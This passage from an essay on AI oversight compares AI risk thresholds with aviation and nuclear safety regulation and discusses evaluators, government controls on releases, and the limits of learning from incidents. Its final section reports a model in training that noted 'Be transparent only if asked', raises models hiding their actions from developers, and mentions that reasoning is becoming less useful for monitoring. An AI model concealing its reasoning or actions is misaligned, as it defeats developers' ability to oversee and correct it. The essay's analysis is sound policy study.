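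METR's first results show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether they affected its findings. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing and have to decide how far to trust METR.

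This kind of oversight can work even when it is confidential. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also keeps its grades of reactor owners secret, yet chief executives and insurers take them seriously. METR has no comparable way to put pressure on companies. An evaluator can publish a critical report, and the embarrassment may be enough to influence a company that markets itself on safety, but it may have much less effect on one that does not.

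Somebody also has to decide when a developer has crossed its own limits. After the Hugging Face breach, an expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading, OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level in its risk policy. The definition is open to dispute because it refers to finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions about it. Boeing's classification of MCAS as "major" raised a similar problem. The limit was clear, but Boeing decided which side of it a failure was on, though the FAA at least had the authority to overrule the company.

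### Government control before release

The United States government showed in June 2026 that it could take an AI model off the market. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing.

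Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX just as abruptly. But aircraft makers know in advance which requirements a design must meet, and the reason for the grounding was public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the action against Anthropic to an apparent report from Amazon that a model's safeguards could be bypassed, and finds no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind the action.

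The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that in October outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Participating companies may know more, but other developers cannot design a model to meet a standard they have not seen, and researchers cannot check whether the standard is any good.

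The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing unless an existing or new statute authorised it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been justified, but fears that a president could use the same power to favour friends and punish critics. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

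*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives a more hopeful assessment of the order because the order provides for a government benchmark that could show when a model has become dangerous. Any lasting approval system would need such a benchmark. But it would measure capability, so it would not by itself establish how much risk is acceptable.

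### Objections to the comparison

Specialists from aviation and nuclear power discussed these parallels with AI developers and researchers at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the OECD's account, under the heading "Beware the analogy", participants objected that the most advanced AI systems are new and constantly changing, with little data on past incidents, and that their risks are hard to estimate because they are general-purpose.

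Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The history supports them, since Farmer's limit line and the AEC staff's proposed accident frequency both came before the Reactor Safety Study. However, reactor analysts could soon use failure rates for pumps and valves from coal plants and chemical works, and there is no comparable data on the parts of an AI model. The nuclear precedent supports proposing a number early more than it supports relying on one. The NRC kept its safety goals out of licensing while it tried them out.

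The objection about general-purpose systems is harder to answer. Engineers can list the functions an aircraft's systems must perform and ask what happens if each function fails. Nobody can write such a list for everything a model might do, but a developer can write one for a narrower use, such as repairing software as an agent in an isolated environment. That list would leave out whatever users do with the model elsewhere, which is most of the use of a publicly available model.

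Participants also warned against holding every kind of risk to the same standard when the evidence differs. Cybercrime is an established problem with a record to study, but the danger from models acting on their own is much newer. A limit on damage from cyberattacks could therefore draw on evidence while a limit on loss of control was still a guess.

The OECD's account raises a different worry, quantification bias. Deciding how safe is safe enough involves a value judgement, and a precise probability can hide that. For example, the comparison with meteorites in the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study looked like a finding but depended on leaving out delayed cancer deaths.

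But putting a number on a risk can also reveal assumptions, even if nobody can verify the number. NASA's managers and engineers could all have called the Shuttle "safe" without noticing that their estimates differed a thousandfold. Rasmussen's team could not establish the true frequency of core melts, but its calculation drew attention to a pair of valves that owners could test monthly at little cost. To get this benefit, a developer has to publish the steps behind its number, or at least show them to someone able to criticise them, because a bare claim that a model's risk is below 1 percent would reveal very little.

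### Harms too large to learn from

Airlines learned from many crashes. No society would accept dozens of AI disasters that each killed thousands of people as a way of learning to prevent them, and nobody could learn from human extinction.

Nuclear power is an intermediate case. Its three major accidents each led to important changes, but engineers had to learn most of what they know from stuck valves, unplanned shutdowns and other minor events. This works when small failures have the same causes as large ones. The incident at Davis-Besse closely resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island, but a record of minor pump failures would not have revealed the danger of a tsunami at Fukushima.

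Some evidence suggests that smaller AI failures come before larger ones. Before its four incidents, Anthropic had recorded milder versions of the same behaviour, and OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". But a group that used a model to make a biological weapon might succeed on its first serious attempt, and a model that tried to deceive its developers might leave them no near misses to study. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its incidents, so catching them is weak evidence that a developer could catch a model that was hiding its actions. Forlini reports a mild example of that problem at OpenAI, where a model in training left notes for later use that included the instruction "Be transparent only if asked".

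Developers found that example by reading the model's written reasoning, which they have used much as crash investigators use flight recorders. But such reasoning is becoming less useful. According to Fortune, OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much it could reveal about potential misbehaviour in tests of Astra.
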